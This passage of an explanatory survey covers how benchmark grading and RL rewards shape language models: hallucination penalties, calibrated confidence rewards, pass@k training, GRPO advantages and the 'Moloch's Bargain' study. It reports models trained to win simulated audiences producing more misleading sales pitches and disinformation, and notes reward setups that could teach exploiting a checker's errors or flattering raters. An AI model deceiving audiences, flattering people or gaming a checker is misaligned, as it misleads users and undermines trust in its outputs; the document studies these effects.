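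Penalizing errors can also change which system comes first. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) graded AI agents on financial tasks, first by how well they met each task's requirements and then with a penalty for hallucinated claims. With the penalty, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 7.58 points and fell from first place to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. Scores typically varied by about 0.26 points between repeated runs, too little to explain DeepSeek's loss. Neighboring ranks may not differ reliably, however. The two models also ran in different harnesses, which may account for some of the gap between them.

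Some benchmarks have undisclosed penalties. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products that look up answers in a collection of documents and subtracted 4 points per error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The researchers didn't tell the providers about the rule, so the results show how cautious the products are by default, but not whether they can adjust to a known penalty.

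### Objections to the penalty

A model that often declines to answer may be of little use. On KGHaluBench, GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half. The KGHaluBench paper recommends that models at least tell users where to find reliable information. The right threshold for answering also differs between, for example, a medical question and a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty depends on the application and that their rule treats all errors as equally serious.

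Penalties for wrong answers also make faulty answer keys more harmful. If the key marks a correct answer as wrong, the model loses one point under ordinary grading. With a three-point penalty (t = 0.75), it loses four. On a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject correct fixes, a penalty could punish a model for justified confidence.

Grading is only one cause of hallucinations, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that evaluations don't directly cause them. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after this stage if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once.

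*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two further explanations for hallucination. One is a proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating on all possible inputs. The other is that training on human ratings rewards answers that agree with the rater. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that changing how a benchmark grades answers affects training rewards only if developers also train on that benchmark.

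### Penalties as training rewards

Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding only correct answers often makes a model's confidence less reliable. Adding a quadratic score for the model's stated confidence improved its accuracy and its confidence estimates.

The penalty rule and the quadratic score are closely related. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a model state its confidence p and counts it as answering whenever p is at least t. Averaging the rescaled rewards over all values of t gives

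2p · c − p²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This equals c minus the quadratic loss, so it is a proper scoring rule.

A fixed penalty teaches a model only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that one earlier method trained a separate model for each penalty, and it presents a way to train one model to follow different confidence targets.

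Some rewards need a safeguard against excessive caution. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a model 1 for a correct answer or for admitting uncertainty, and 0 for an error. Under this reward alone, a model could earn the full score by never answering. The training also penalized large departures from the original model, Qwen3-8B, which rarely declined to answer. After training, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in one set and 27.5% in another, mainly those it would otherwise have answered incorrectly.

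### Training on the average attempt or the best one

In reinforcement learning, a model typically makes several attempts at each problem. Standard training raises the average score, while best-of-k training raises the expected score of the best of k attempts.

The two goals can favor different methods. Method A always scores 0.6. Method B scores 1.0 one time in ten and 0.3 otherwise, for an average of 0.37. With k attempts, B's expected best score is

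1 − 0.7 × 0.9^k.

| Attempts | Method A: best score | Method B: expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Best-of-k training therefore favors B when k is six or more. This creates the same incentive to gamble as a contest with a single prize, except that all the attempts come from one model.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a formula for estimating the expected best score among k attempts. They show that k sets how steeply the reward rises with rank, much as the exponent r does in a contest. With eight sampled attempts, the formula weights all eight equally if k = 1 and counts only the best if k = 8. If k = 4, the best attempt gets half the weight, the second-best 29% and the third-best 14%.

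### More solutions found, less reliable single attempts

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers measure success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Walder and Karkhanis compared standard training with training for the best of eight attempts. The table shows some of their results on new problems.

| Model and test | Pass@1, standard | Pass@1, best of 8 | Pass@16, standard | Pass@16, best of 8 |
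|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |

In mathematics and coding, the models solved more problems in 16 attempts but fewer in a single attempt. On the puzzles, which were very hard for these models, best-of-8 training much improved both results. Standard training had stalled on them, probably because the model explored too little to find solutions it could learn from.

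Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain why single attempts can get worse. On any one question, whatever improves the chance of success in one attempt also improves it in eight. The conflict arises between questions, because training for pass@k gives each question a weight of

k(1 − p)^(k−1),

where p is the model's current chance of solving it in one attempt. For k = 8, a question with a 10% chance has a weight of 3.8, one with a 50% chance has 0.06, and one with a 90% chance has less than a millionth. All questions share the same model weights, so changes that help with the hard ones can damage performance on the easy ones, and the training program barely registers the damage.

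In one test, training a small mathematics model for pass@8 raised its pass@8 from 83.8% to 85.5% and lowered its pass@1 from 70.1% to 67.7%, averaged over five runs. The chance of getting a correct answer would fall by 2.4 percentage points for someone who asks once and rise by only 1.7 points for someone who asks eight times.

One remedy is to train first for the best of k attempts and then for single attempts. Walder and Karkhanis found that lowering k from 8 to 1 late in training kept gains in pass@k without sacrificing pass@1.

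Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, tried the same order, pass@k training followed by standard training, on logic puzzles. A model with seven billion parameters solved 12.9% in one attempt after standard training alone, 17.9% after pass@k training alone, and 30.8% after both stages. Much of the increase from 17.9% to 30.8% came from cryptography puzzles, where its success rate rose from 14% to 97%. A model with 32 billion parameters benefited little from the added pass@k stage, solving 46.8% after both stages and 45.2% after standard training alone. Part of these gains may come from the extra stage of training rather than the order.

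### When the best attempt is all that counts

Rewarding the best attempt makes sense when one success is enough and someone can recognize it. In formal mathematics, for example, a program can check every proof, so a thousand failed attempts waste only computing time.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained an open model on one research problem at a time, with 25,600 attempts per problem. They wanted a single record-breaking solution and didn't care about the average. Their training objective was

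log(average of e^(β × reward)),

where a larger β puts more emphasis on the best attempts. With β = 1 this favors method A from the earlier example, and with β = 10 it favors B.

The method improved the best known bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a program for a graphics processor that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars.

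Even here, the steepest reward isn't always best. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that too large a β made early training unstable, so they adjusted it during training. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a large β may also reduce exploration of ideas that score poorly at first but could lead to better ones.

Best-of-k training also needs a reliable checker. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of 16 wrong answers about 15% of the time. Training would then reward the model for finding the checker's mistakes. Best-of-k training is also a poor fit for a chatbot whose users see one answer and can't easily tell whether it is right.

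### Why group-relative rewards aren't winner-take-all

A common training method called GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, samples a group of answers to each question and compares them. Each answer gets an advantage of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If three answers had rewards of 72, 70 and 58, their advantages would be 0.86, 0.54 and −1.40, so training would reinforce the second-best answer more than 60% as strongly as the best. If two of eight answers were correct, both would get an advantage of 1.73. If all eight were correct, every advantage would be zero.

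GRPO compares each answer with the group average and doesn't make the answers compete for a prize. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO and several similar methods all increase a quantity that rises with the probability of a correct answer. Training therefore doesn't favor making some answers worse so that others look better.

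A developer can still combine group comparisons with best-of-k training. In one method from *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), a correct answer gets credit only to the extent that the model's other attempts would have failed. If the model gives eight answers and k = 4, the credit depends on the chance that three of the other seven, drawn at random, are all wrong. That chance is 57% if two of the eight answers are correct and zero if six are.

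### Moloch's Bargain

Training can also make a model compete for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice and discarded the other message. This is winner-take-all, because a message that gets 11 of the 20 votes counts as much as one that gets all 20.

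A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The table shows its results. The gain is how far the model's win rate against the untrained model exceeds 50%. Another AI model judged which messages were misleading.

| Task and problem | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
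| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the instructions told the models to stick to the facts. One trained model, for example, described a watch case as silicone when the product information didn't mention the material.

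The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of messages to 2.41%. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40%, but its starting rate was so low that this amounts to about four more messages per thousand.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, education and income instead of a short biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by an average of 18%, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average. The test for disinformation was broad, since it flagged any number that wasn't in the source material.

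Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated audiences. The test didn't measure whether the pitches deceived people.

El and Zou trained every model on comparisons between messages and none on an absolute reward, so their experiment can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of training to please an audience. A model trained on each message's own rating might learn to invent the same details if the audience liked them. Separating the two effects would require a second group of models, trained on the same audience's ratings of each message on its own.
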